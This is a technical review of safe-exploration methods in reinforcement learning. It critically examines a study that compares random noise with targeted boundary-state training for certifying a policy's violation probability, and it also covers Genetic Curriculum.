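The expansion rule grew out of research on tuning systems that are expensive or dangerous to test. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which searches for a system's best setting while avoiding settings that fall below a safety threshold. One application in the paper was therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting an estimate and an error bar. SafeOpt converges to the best setting reachable under the safety constraint, which may not be the best one overall.

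SafeOpt can try any setting certified as safe next, but a rover has to drive to a state before testing it. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore also required a safe path to each state and a safe path out of it. They proved that their algorithm, SafeMDP, explores the entire safely reachable part of a finite Markov decision process without violating the safety constraint.

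Level set estimation is a related problem in which one looks for the boundary where an unknown function crosses a threshold and may sample on both sides of it. The "straddle" rule of 2005 samples wherever the score

$$1.96\,\sigma(s)-|\mu(s)-h|$$

is highest. Here μ(s) is the estimate and σ(s) its standard error, so the rule favours points that are both uncertain and close to the threshold. Zhang (2018) lists it as a heuristic with no theory behind it. The LSE algorithm, which *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) proposed, generalises the score and classifies points correctly with high probability, up to a chosen tolerance.

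The methods differ mainly in the multiplier on σ. According to *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, methods that set this multiplier by rule of thumb have no theoretical guarantee, while values with a guarantee have to grow. Of these methods, the straddle rule is closest to how Prashant and Easwaran generate states, since both target the uncertain edge.

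### When the agent doesn't know how it moves

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to learn its own dynamics, for instance how a drone responds to its controls in turbulent air, rather than knowing in advance where every move leads. The method keeps a set of all the models of the dynamics that fit the data so far. The agent carries out a plan only if it is safe under every model in the set and ends in a region known to be safe. Among such plans, the agent picks one that leads to a highly uncertain state under at least one of the models.

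The agent learns something whether or not it reaches the uncertain state. If it does, it takes a measurement there. If it doesn't, the model that predicted it would was inaccurate at some point along the way, and the data from that point correct the model. Earlier methods for safely learning whole policies, such as ActSafe, have to reset the system between trials, whereas this one learns from a single continuous run.

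Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe throughout and stops exploring within a finite number of rounds. Given some extra time to move around inside the safe region, it can then certify every policy that is safe by a small margin and connected to the policies it began with. The limit on the number of rounds grows at least with the inverse square of the tolerance on the dynamics, so halving the tolerance at least quadruples the limit. The safety margin can't be smaller than a multiple of the largest random disturbance.

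The word "connected" matters because a method that runs only safe policies can't discover a safe policy that unsafe ones separate from the rest. Suppose a car can clear a ditch at 80 km/h but falls in at any speed between 20 and 70. Jumping at 80 is safe, but an agent that extends its certified speeds little by little from a standstill will never discover this. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such policies from the theorem. Exploring with noise in a simulator isn't limited to safe policies.

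### Following the gap in finite models

When the states can be listed, an agent can work through the transitions one by one instead of assuming smoothness. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) bounds the highest probability with which any policy could reach a set of target states. If the targets are the unsafe states, this is the worst-case violation probability. Except in known end states, every action starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The algorithm simulates a run, always choosing an action with the highest upper bound. It then works backwards along the run, replacing each action's bounds with the average of its successors' bounds, weighted by their probabilities. It repeats this until the gap between the bounds at the start state falls below a chosen precision.

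For example, a vehicle can take one of two roads. On road A it crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise arrives. On road B it arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters an industrial estate with ten thousand unmapped junctions. After an update for each road, the lower and upper bounds on A's crash probability are both 0.2. The upper bound for B is only 0.1, even if every route through the estate ends in a crash. The worst risk is therefore exactly 0.2, and the algorithm can stop without mapping the estate. The start state's bounds become tight while most other states stay completely uncertain, because their uncertainty can't affect the worst risk.

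That version requires known transition probabilities. For systems that can only be sampled, the 2014 paper has a second algorithm whose bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, but it is far too slow to be practical. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a toy example with one uncertain action, which leads to the target or a dead end with equal probability. On this example, the algorithm takes more than a billion steps before its first update.

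Ashok and colleagues count how often each transition occurs and apply the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to each one. After n tries of an action, the margin is √(ln(1/δ_T)/2n), where δ_T is that transition's share of δ. In the toy example, with δ_T = 0.1, suppose one of five tries reaches the target and four reach the dead end. The margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on reaching the target falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 tries the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The algorithm chooses actions at random in its first round, when it has no useful bounds, and uses the bounds to guide its choices in later rounds.

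The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems. Given only a lower limit on the transition probabilities, it produced an interval narrower than 0.1 on six of them. With the number of successors of each action as well, it did so on all 16. On one problem with 27,766 states, the algorithm with this extra information visited only 7% of the states, and its upper and lower bounds agreed to the precision reported.

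Unlike counts of failed runs, transition counts also remain valid when the policy changes, because they describe the environment. An agent can therefore collect them with random pushes or from generated start states. If the states are Markov, one can compute a new policy's violation probability from the estimated model without new runs. This calculation avoids the factor α^H, which makes old failure counts almost useless for a new policy.

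The drawback is that errors add up over a run, so an error of 0.001 in each step's failure probability can become 0.2 over 200 steps. Guaranteeing a per-step error of at most 0.001 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about seven million tries of every relevant action at δ_T = 10⁻⁶. For a single finished policy, using 1,000 test runs to get a tight bound usually takes far less data.

### What random actions reach

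Random exploration can do very badly when the important states lie at the end of a long sequence of choices. Take a chain of 20 states beyond the start. In each state one of two actions leads forward and the other returns the agent to the start, so a random step succeeds half the time. Let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to reach state n. The agent first has to reach state n − 1 and then take one more step, which fails half the time and forces it to begin again. This gives

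$$E(n)=E(n-1)+1+\tfrac12E(n)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(n)=2^{\,n+1}-2$$

For n = 20 that is 2,097,150 steps. An agent that remembers which actions failed and returns to the furthest state it knows needs at most 230 steps.

A trained policy with added noise can be worse at reaching the edge than a purely random one, because the policy steers away from it. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples needs ten wrong pushes in a row to get near its limit, and any correct push undoes the progress. With two possible pushes and an exploration rate of 0.2, a wrong push has probability 0.1. Ten in a row then take about 11 billion steps on average, or seven years at 50 pushes per second. A real cart would usually get there sooner, since one correct push rarely cancels all the others. Noise that persists for a whole run can also shorten the wait. If the same action leads forward in every state of the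 chain, an agent that picks one action at random and repeats it throughout the run reaches the end in about half of its runs.

Random choices can mislead a tester in the same way. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), a corrected rewrite of the 2014 paper, notes that simulating a system with uniformly random choices estimates only a lower bound on the worst case. If a crash requires one particular option at each of ten two-way choices, random runs crash about once in 1,024 tries, while the worst policy crashes every time.

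The advantage of noise is that its coverage doesn't rely on a model. If every action keeps some positive probability, an agent that restarts forever will eventually try each action in each reachable state of a finite system arbitrarily many times. This holds without a Lipschitz constant, a known safe set or an estimate of where the boundary lies, so a mistake about any of these can't keep the agent away from a dangerous state. This result doesn't bound how long the agent will take or how often it will fail on the way.

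### What entropy regularization proves

The objective can also encourage randomness through entropy regularization, which rewards the learner for higher entropy, a measure of how evenly its policy spreads its choices. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) compares two algorithms for an agent that must reach a goal while keeping the probability that it enters an unsafe state first under a limit p.

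Before each run, both algorithms choose a policy by solving an optimisation problem. They estimate how dangerous each action is and add three times an uncertainty term, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. If no policy keeps the total of these inflated estimates below p, they use a baseline policy with a known level of safety. The first algorithm subtracts a bonus from the cost of rarely tried actions. The second replaces this bonus with an entropy term.

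The entropy term changes the objective but not the constraints, so the safety theorem is the same for both algorithms. The chosen policy respects p with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Entropy doesn't tighten the safety guarantee in any of the three senses. According to the theorems, it improves the regret, meaning the total extra cost over K runs compared with the best safe policy. If p_s is the baseline's violation probability, the first algorithm's regret is at most of the order

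$$\frac{1}{p-p_s}\,|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T^3K}$$

where |X| and |A| count the states and actions and T is the longest possible run. The bound for the second algorithm lacks the factor 1/(p − p_s), which becomes very large when the baseline is barely safe enough.

That improvement can't hold as stated for very small p. Under the paper's printed formulas, the uncertainty at the start state alone rules out every policy until the agent has completed at least 14|X| ln(2|X||A|K/δ)/p runs, so both algorithms use the baseline until then. If the baseline adds a fixed amount of regret per run, the regret over this period grows in proportion to 1/p, while the claimed bound grows only with 1/√p, apart from logarithms. The bound must be missing some dependence on the safety limit.

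The supporting experiment is small, with five states and averages over five runs. Mazumdar and colleagues report that the baseline policy enters the unsafe state in 11.6% of runs, but the transition probabilities in the paper give about 8.7%. Both figures are far below the 50% limit, so the experiment doesn't test a barely safe baseline, where the theorems predict the largest improvement.

Mazumdar and colleagues multiply the entropy term by the uncertainty of each action, so it encourages variety mainly where data are scarce. Their baseline policy, however, uses undirected noise. If the designer knows a set of states that every run must pass through before it can become unsafe, the baseline can act uniformly at random in all other states. For example, if the probability of becoming unsafe is limited to 50%, runs last at most five steps, and each state in the set has a perfectly safe action,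 choosing that action with probability 0.9 is enough.

### What the targeted guarantees assume

The expansion rule can certify unsafe states if its Lipschitz constant is too small. If the agent on the line assumes L = 0.5 instead of 2, a single accurate measurement at 0 certifies everything up to 1.8, and nearly half of that region is unsafe. A constant that is too large is safe but slows expansion. With L = 10, the agent needs 21 measurements to certify up to 0.8, compared with four at L = 2. Measurements alone can't show that the constant is large enough, since a narrow dip in the score could always lie between two measured points.

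The error bars must also contain the true values. Suppose the agent claims an error of at most 0.1, but its readings are all 0.3 too high. With L = 2, the measurement at 0 certifies states up to 0.6, the next up to 0.9, and the third up to 1.05, which is beyond the true edge. Each step starts from the previous one, so a consistent error carries the agent across the boundary. Prajapat and colleagues get their error bars from a Gaussian process and need a known limit on how complex the true dynamics can be. If the real system exceeds that limit, the proof does not apply.

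Without a safe starting set, the agent has nothing to expand from, and its first action may be unsafe. Prajapat and colleagues require this set to be a region where the agent can remain indefinitely and move between any two points under every model that still fits the data.

The induction also doesn't cover random transitions, such as a rover skidding from a certified cell into an uncertified one. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, criticise earlier safe exploration methods for neglecting such randomness. Their version for finite state spaces certifies a state only if the agent can reach it and return without leaving safe states despite the random transitions, but it requires known transition probabilities. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues can learn these probabilities, but only for a finite set of states and with a known lower limit on the smallest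 probability. If that limit is too high, the algorithm may wrongly rule out a rare transition to an unsafe state.

The size of the state space is the most practical obstacle. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) notes that the volume to search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each variable is divided into 20 cells, a rover with two coordinates has 400 states, the cart with four variables has 160,000, and a drone with twelve variables has about 4 × 10¹⁵.

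Prashant and Easwaran avoid the grid by sampling states from a neural network's compressed representation, but they lose the known Lipschitz constant and the proven error bars. None of the expansion theorems applies to the states they generate, so the retrained policy must still be re-certified.

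## The direct comparison: random noise against generated boundary states

Prashant and Easwaran trained some agents with one of two kinds of random noise and others on situations chosen because they were close to the undetermined region. They then computed an interval for each finished policy's violation probability. In both test environments, the targeted training gave the narrowest interval, and both kinds of noise gave wider intervals than ordinary further training. But the results are hard to interpret because the paper's formula doesn't reproduce the reported numbers.

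The study also exists as a three-page conference paper, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), which has the same results but fewer details of the design.

### Learning the first policy

Every agent first learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

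A single batch of data can push the policy too far, so PPO limits the size of each change. Let r be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be the estimated advantage. PPO adjusts the network to maximise the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it, and c is usually 0.2. Suppose the cart pushed right with probability 0.5 and the push worked out well. Raising the probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain until the agent has collected new data. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

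PPO learns only from the states its current policy visits, so once the cart balances well, another 100,000 runs of the same training add little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### Compressing what the agent has seen

The agents receive images of the environment instead of a list of positions and speeds. An image has thousands of pixel values, too many for a simple boundary to separate safe states from unsafe ones, so Prashant and Easwaran compress each image with a variational autoencoder (VAE).

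A VAE has two networks. The encoder turns an image s into a small bell curve of possible codes, Q(z | s), where z is a short list of numbers. The decoder turns a code drawn from that curve back into an image. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid s)}\big[\ln P(s\mid z)\big]\;+\;0.6\;\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid s)\,\|\,P(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to pull all the codes towards one shared bell curve P(z). Without this pull, the encoder could leave large gaps between its codes, and a code from a gap might decode to nonsense. The pull also means that neighbouring codes usually decode to similar images. Prashant and Easwaran chose the factor of 0.6, which somewhat favours accurate images over evenly spread codes.

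After each run of the first training phase, the VAE trains on the images from that run. It therefore gets the least training on the states the agent rarely visits, which are the ones the method later uses it for.

### Fitting the two boundaries

After the first phase, they sample 1,000 runs of the policy and label each as safe or unsafe. Both certificates are linear functions of the code, B(z) = w·z + b.

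The strict region begins as the codes of the start states and grows. The algorithm pools the states from the safe runs only, then repeatedly adjusts w and b so that the region also includes the states that followed those already inside it. The lenient region begins as nearly the whole code space, and the algorithm shrinks it using the states from the unsafe runs.

### From the boundary back to the start

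Prashant and Easwaran describe two ways to use the undetermined region in the second phase. In the first, they draw codes from between the two boundaries, decode them into images, and have an expert set up the simulator to start a run from the state each image shows. The expert is necessary because the simulator requires the underlying positions and speeds, which the decoder doesn't produce.

The second way, their Algorithm 2, needs neither an expert nor a simulator that can start anywhere:

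1. Encode the recorded runs and pick out every state that falls between the boundaries.
2. Add the neighbouring codes within a distance of 0.05 and decode them all.
3. Find the recorded runs that contain any of the decoded states.
4. Collect the start states of those runs, and continue training from starts drawn uniformly from this collection.

Algorithm 2 uses the generated states only to help decide which runs to pick. It never starts the agent in one, so the agent has to reach the undetermined region again by itself. The generated states add little to the choice of runs, because a distance of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation if the codes follow the usual standard normal distribution, which makes the neighbours near copies of recorded states. Since a decoded image will almost never match a recorded one pixel for pixel, the matching must use some tolerance, which the pseudocode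 doesn't specify.

Prashant and Easwaran say that their experiments cover both ways, but their table has only one row for their method, and their outline of the procedure names Algorithm 2. The main result is therefore probably a comparison between noise and selected start states. In the standard CartPole task, the cart and pole always start almost centred, upright and still. If the experiment kept those starts, Algorithm 2 could only choose among nearly identical states, which would probably change little.

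### The intervals after the second phase

The two environments are CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. After a shared first phase of 100,000 runs, each method gets another 100,000. Fitting the boundaries takes an extra 1,000 runs, or 1% of a phase, so the methods use nearly the same number of runs. The number of steps may differ more, because a run that ends in a fall is shorter.

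The comparison includes plain PPO, PPO with epsilon-greedy exploration at a rate of 0.2, and PPO with Gaussian noise added to the transitions. It also includes three published methods that adapt the training environments to the agent: CoDE, Genetic Curriculum and Curriculum Adversarial Training. All intervals use N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. Rewards are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ant: interval | Width | Reward | CartPole: interval | Width | Reward |
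|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 0.11–0.41 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Targeted states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Plain PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.22–0.48 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.19–0.52 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Transition noise | 0.12–0.51 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.12–0.51 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| CoDE | 0.08–0.29 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
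| Genetic Curriculum | 0.14–0.45 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.06–0.24 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Prashant and Easwaran attribute the differences to what the agent knows. They argue that an agent can wander into states it has hardly met without having broken any rule yet. These states are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, which keeps the upper and lower figures apart. Noise spreads the agent's experience without regard to this uncertainty, while their method sends the agent back to the uncertain states. They conclude that trainers should target a policy's uncertainty directly instead of relying on "exploratory heuristics". They also point out that the safety gain comes with almost no loss of reward, as their policies are within 0.02 of the best in both environments.

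In the table, targeted training gives much narrower intervals than either kind of noise. The evidence that noise widens the interval is weaker, since epsilon-greedy exploration's interval on Ant is only one point wider than plain PPO's. Genetic Curriculum's interval on Ant is also wider than plain PPO's, so targeting alone doesn't guarantee a narrow one.

The targeted interval is 60% as wide as the adversarial one on Ant and 56% as wide on CartPole, so its relative advantage is about the same in both environments. These widths don't support Prashant and Easwaran's further argument that their method copes better with complex environments, which they base on Curriculum Adversarial Training coming close to it on CartPole but not on Ant. Two environments would also be too few to establish a trend.

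### The formula doesn't give these numbers

According to the conference version, both ends of each interval come from the short scenario formula, each using the violation count of a different certificate. One count is the number of unsafe runs and the other is the number of safe runs, so the counts add up to 1,000 and the formula's two results must add up to more than one. But the largest such sum in the table is 0.71.

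Subtracting the result for safe runs from one, as a proper lower bound requires, doesn't reproduce the table either. With a two-parameter certificate, the interval would then be 12 to 17 percentage points wide, whatever the number of failures. More parameters would widen the interval, but for any fixed number of parameters the width varies by no more than about five points, while the widths in the table range from 5 points to 39.

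Prashant and Easwaran give the exact construction of the lenient certificate only in a supplement. Either they compute the upper figure in some other way or the table contains errors.

Most of the intervals are also wider than they need to be. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, an exact binomial interval is at most about 10.5 points wide, and Hoeffding's looser inequality gives 12.3. Thirteen of the sixteen intervals in the table are wider than both. Averaging over several random seeds, as the table does, can't explain the extra width, because the average of widths below 10.5 is also below 10.5. Counting failures in the same 1,000 runs would have given the noise-trained policies far tighter intervals.

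The narrowest interval, 0.10–0.15, is narrower than 1,000 runs normally justify, because the exact interval for a failure rate near 12.5% is about seven points wide. An average over seeds could be that narrow if some seeds rarely failed and others failed often.

### Reading the lower figures instead

The lower figures may be more informative than the widths. If they come from the formula that uses the count of unsafe runs, as the text suggests, they are approximate upper bounds on the violation probability. For the same N, δ and certificate size, they would then increase with the number of failures, so they rank the policies by how often they failed.

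Working backwards with a two-parameter certificate gives these approximate failure counts per 1,000 runs:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 76 | 162 |
| Targeted states | 60 | 68 |
| Plain PPO | 153 | 162 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 170 | 144 |
| Transition noise | 85 | 85 |
| CoDE | 52 | 110 |
| Genetic Curriculum | 101 | 36 |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 60 | 68 |

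On this reading, targeted states still beat noise, but by much less. Transition noise now looks useful, with 44% fewer failures than plain PPO on Ant and 48% fewer on CartPole. CoDE has the fewest failures on Ant, and Genetic Curriculum has the fewest on CartPole. The case against transition noise therefore depends entirely on the upper figures, whose origin is unclear.

The failure counts are reconstructed, and they are approximate because the formula was applied to averages over seeds. If the certificate had more parameters, the implied counts would be lower in every row, but the order of the rows would be the same.

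### A safer policy or better knowledge?

Every second-phase interval is computed for a retrained policy from the same number of runs, so if the targeted method's narrower interval is real, it must come from a change in how the policy behaves.

Taken at face value, the table suggests that targeted states give a safer policy than plain PPO or epsilon-greedy exploration, because their whole interval lies below the other two on both environments. But this comparison depends on the lower ends of the other two intervals, which have no valid guarantee. The intervals for targeted states and transition noise overlap on both environments, so they don't show which of those two policies fails less.

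A lower failure rate can explain only part of the narrowing. If the true rates are at the midpoints of the reported intervals, the rate on Ant would fall from about 33% with plain PPO to about 14% with targeted states. That drop would narrow an exact binomial interval from about ten percentage points to seven, but the reported interval narrows from 25 points to nine. On CartPole, the interval would similarly narrow from ten points to seven, but the reported one narrows from 22 to five.

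The rest of the narrowing might come from the gap between the two boundaries. If, for example, the upper figure counted every run that left the strict region, the width would be roughly the share of runs that passed through undetermined states without clearly failing. Training in those states could well reduce that share. The width would then describe the policy's behaviour relative to two fitted boundaries rather than a margin of error. Prashant and Easwaran, however, treat the bounds as statistical limits, and for CartPole they plot them against the actual violation probability as the number of sampled runs grows.

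Separating the two explanations would take a different experiment, in which the tester freezes the policy, samples extra runs from states near the boundary, refits both certificates and checks whether the undetermined region shrinks. Any improvement would then come from knowledge alone, since the policy would be the same.

The interval can also narrow while safety gets worse. Plain PPO on Ant narrowed it from 30 points to 25, but raised the lower end from 0.11 to 0.20 and the upper end from 0.41 to 0.45. The reward also rose, from 0.62 to 0.81, so a comparison based only on width and reward would favor the policy with the worse safety figures.

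### Was the noise given a fair chance?

Epsilon-greedy exploration fits poorly with PPO. PPO already explores by sampling each action from its policy's probabilities, and its update assumes that the data come from that policy. Suppose the policy pushes the cart left with probability 0.01. If one step in five is instead chosen at random, with left and right equally likely, the probability of a left push rises to 0.108, almost eleven times as high. If the trainer ignores this, left pushes get almost eleven times their proper weight in the update.

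If the trainer corrects for it, r starts at 0.01/0.108, or about 0.09, far below the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipped objective then gives no weight to random pushes that turned out badly and about 9% of the usual weight to those that turned out well. The agent can still learn to recover from the states the pushes lead to. But the poor results for epsilon-greedy exploration may be due more to combining it with PPO than to noise in general. Schulman and colleagues suggest an entropy bonus, which suits PPO better. Prashant and Easwaran don't report a comparison with a stronger bonus.

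The strength of the transition noise is another unknown. On CartPole, the reward with transition noise fell from 0.80 after the first phase to 0.62, so this training made the agent worse at its task. The noise may have been too strong. A fair test would try several strengths and report the best result, or all of them.

Neither version states whether the noise was off when the final 1,000 runs were sampled. If it was on, the low reward and the wide interval are partly due to the disturbed environment rather than the policy.

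The transition-noise intervals are also identical, 0.12–0.51 on both Ant and CartPole, although the rewards differ. This could be a coincidence. If each end of an interval could plausibly take any of ten values, a given method would match by chance about 1% of the time, and at least one of seven methods would match about 7% of the time. A copying error seems at least as likely, and in that case the study has a transition-noise result for only one environment. The conference version has the same pair of intervals.

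The study doesn't report the spread across seeds, and its main text doesn't say how many seeds it used. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024), which this method extends, used five seeds and reported standard deviations. Without standard deviations for this study, readers can't tell whether the one-point difference between plain PPO and epsilon-greedy exploration on Ant is due to chance. The large differences are less likely to be, but a single failed training run among five could shift a mean considerably. Prashant and Easwaran call random noise "significantly less effective" without reporting a statistical test.

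### Which starts, and which rule?

The targeted method changes the start states during training, but Prashant and Easwaran don't say which start states the final test used. They assume that the sampled runs represent deployment, but they also write that the training distribution of start states is "maintained" until they construct the certificates. If the final test used the selected starts, the targeted intervals would cover a different set of situations from all the others. Those starts had led to trouble before, so they might make the test harder, and the targeted policy would then deserve more credit, but its interval still wouldn't apply to deployment.

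The choice of start states can also make a policy look safer than it is. Prashant and Easwaran note that a trainer can remove an unsafe start state from the training distribution. Suppose a policy fails in 20% of runs, and a quarter of those failures come from starts where it always fails. If the tester also removes those starts from the test, the failure rate drops to 15.8% although the policy hasn't changed.

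Curcio and colleagues avoid this by keeping the starting states used for training separate from those used for verification. Each new verification samples from the same full range of starting states and disturbances, however the training set changes.

The procedure begins by "determining an unsafe set of states", but neither version defines that set for Ant or CartPole. A violation probability of 10% in CartPole could mean that the cart drifts slightly too far or that the pole falls over. Readers can still use the numbers to rank methods under the same rule, but can't compare them with failure rates from other studies.

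### What a flat boundary can separate

A linear certificate divides the code space in two with a flat boundary. This suits CartPole poorly, because the cart can run off either end of its track and the pole can fall to either side, so the safe states lie in the middle. If one number in the code tracks the cart's position, no single flat boundary can exclude both ends while keeping the middle.

A flat boundary could work if the code contained something like the cart's distance from the centre. The VAE's training doesn't specifically encourage encoding that distance, because it only rewards reconstructing the image, and a cart on the left looks different from a cart on the right.

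Singh and Easwaran had this problem without using a VAE. Their cart had to stay between positions −1 and 1, and they fitted a two-parameter certificate. For their safer policy, the certified region stopped at the danger zone on one side and extended slightly into it on the other. In all three of their tasks, the certified region contained unsafe states. In a navigation task, they gave the safer policy a 99.7% probability of safe behaviour, yet 2,431 recorded states in the certified region were also in the area the agent was supposed to avoid.

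Part of that overlap comes from their safety rule, which let a run spend about two steps in the forbidden area and still count as safe. Labelling whole runs causes a related problem in the 2026 study. When a run is safe, all its states count towards the strict region, including any the agent survived by luck, so a state is included even if half the runs through it are unsafe.

The two boundaries may also cross, because Prashant and Easwaran fit the two sets of weights separately. They assume that the strict region lies inside the lenient one, since they build both from the same runs. But in a code with two or more numbers, one flat-sided region contains another only if their boundaries are parallel. Otherwise some codes pass the strict test and fail the lenient one. This does no harm if the boundaries cross far from any real state, but they don't report checking where they cross.

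The strict certificate is supposed to maximise the lowest score among the next states. As printed, this problem has no finite maximum, because raising the offset b raises every score by the same amount and the safety constraint doesn't involve the boundary. The pseudocode raises the highest score instead of the lowest. The final position of the boundary may therefore depend heavily on the learning rate and on when the algorithm stops. Singh and Easwaran's earlier algorithm is less prone to this problem because it counts only next states that lie outside the region.

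### Does a short distance mean a similar risk?

Prashant and Easwaran chose a VAE because it places similar observations close together, which lets them look for new risky states near known ones. But similar images can carry very different risks. A single image of a pole leaning ten degrees doesn't show whether it is falling or swinging back, so both cases get the same code and no boundary can separate them. Encoding several consecutive images together would fix this, but the description of the VAE mentions only the pixel values of the states.

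The pole also takes up a small part of the image, so a slightly wrong angle adds little to the decoder's error, though it may determine whether the cart can recover. Prashant and Easwaran recognise a version of this problem, writing that without knowing the dynamics, it is impossible to generate subsequent states for safe training unless the code preserves which states are adjacent. They present Algorithm 2 as a way around this because its transitions come from real runs. The algorithm still relies on the code to identify which runs came close to danger.

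The study lacks a control that would test this reliance directly. One such control would run the second phase from the same number of start states, picked at random from the recorded runs. If that did as well as Algorithm 2, the benefit would come from changing the mix of starts, and the certificates and the VAE would be unnecessary. A simpler control would restart from the initial states of the failed runs, which requires only the safe and unsafe labels.

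## Experiments on training with noise, adversaries and difficult states

Prashant and Easwaran didn't test whether an agent would do just as well by practising on its own failed runs, without a fitted boundary. Song and Schneider (2022) ran a similar test on a simulated two-legged walker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*. The walker fell in 10.2% of test runs after ordinary training, 24.5% after practice on failures found at random, and 4.0% after practice on failures that their method had bred from one another. As in most training experiments, they counted failures but didn't compute an interval for the violation probability.

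### Breeding difficult scenarios

In Genetic Curriculum, a scenario is the list of random numbers that the simulator would otherwise draw itself, such as the sizes of obstacles or the time when a motor weakens. The algorithm generates 100 random scenarios, runs the current policy on each and keeps those the policy fails. It then produces new scenarios by swapping random sections between two failed ones, and occasionally inserts new random numbers. Shorter scenarios are more likely to become parents, which tends to remove details unrelated to the failure. Once the algorithm has collected enough failures, the agent trains on them and the search restarts with the new policy.

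This requires a simulator that accepts such lists and a rule for what counts as failure, but no map of the safe region. Song and Schneider tested the trained policies on new random scenarios rather than the bred ones, so the policies' failure rates estimate the violation probability under the benchmark's distribution.

The table gives failure rates in percent, with standard errors. The first two results columns are for ordinary training and Genetic Curriculum. The other two are for training against an adversary that pushes the robot (RARL) and against one that sometimes takes over the robot's actions (PR-MDP).

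| Task | Ordinary | Genetic Curriculum | RARL | PR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, random obstacles | 10.20 ± 0.71 | 3.96 ± 0.37 | 91.27 ± 3.28 | 11.23 ± 0.36 |
| Two-legged walker, motor faults | 3.62 ± 0.58 | 2.16 ± 0.45 | 5.97 ± 2.87 | 2.85 ± 0.40 |
| Lunar lander, engine faults | 5.19 ± 1.20 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 73.56 ± 13.52 | 2.24 ± 0.90 |
| Walking robot with load, motor faults | 4.31 ± 1.00 | 2.35 ± 1.11 | 79.01 ± 16.82 | 3.88 ± 1.75 |
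| Hopping robot with load, motor faults | 12.99 ± 3.52 | 7.30 ± 2.79 | 85.61 ± 9.77 | 12.46 ± 4.70 |

Song and Schneider claim that their agents are two to eight times less likely to fail than ordinary ones. The ratios in their table range from 1.7 to 8.1. For the two robots carrying loads, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The evidence is much stronger for the lander and the obstacle course, although the obstacle course had only three training seeds.

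The table compares policies after equal amounts of training, so it doesn't count the extra runs Genetic Curriculum uses to look for failures. On the lander, Song and Schneider also counted every simulator step. By that measure, Genetic Curriculum improved more slowly at first but still ended with the better policy.

Song and Schneider attribute the harm from training on random failures to a lack of overlap between scenarios. In their account, bred scenarios share sections, so what the agent learns in one carries over to the next. They found that turning one training scenario into the next would take an average of 10.6 changed values for bred failures and 23.3 for random ones. Similarity can't be the full explanation, because breeding without fresh random numbers gave an average of 10.4 but a failure rate of 8.5%, which Song and Schneider attribute to narrower coverage. They give no error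 bars for these variants. Still, replaying failures is clearly not a safe substitute for choosing them well, and we can't predict what the control missing from Prashant and Easwaran's study would have shown.

### Turning failure counts into bounds

Song and Schneider used 1,000 test scenarios for the obstacle course and 2,500 for the other tasks. Suppose a single policy had exactly the average failure rate. The exact binomial formula then gives these one-sided upper bounds at δ = 0.001:

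| Policy | Failures in tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lander, ordinary training | 130 in 2,500 | 6.7% |
| Lander, Genetic Curriculum | 16 in 2,500 | 1.3% |
| Obstacle course, ordinary training | 102 in 1,000 | 13.5% |
| Obstacle course, Genetic Curriculum | 40 in 1,000 | 6.3% |

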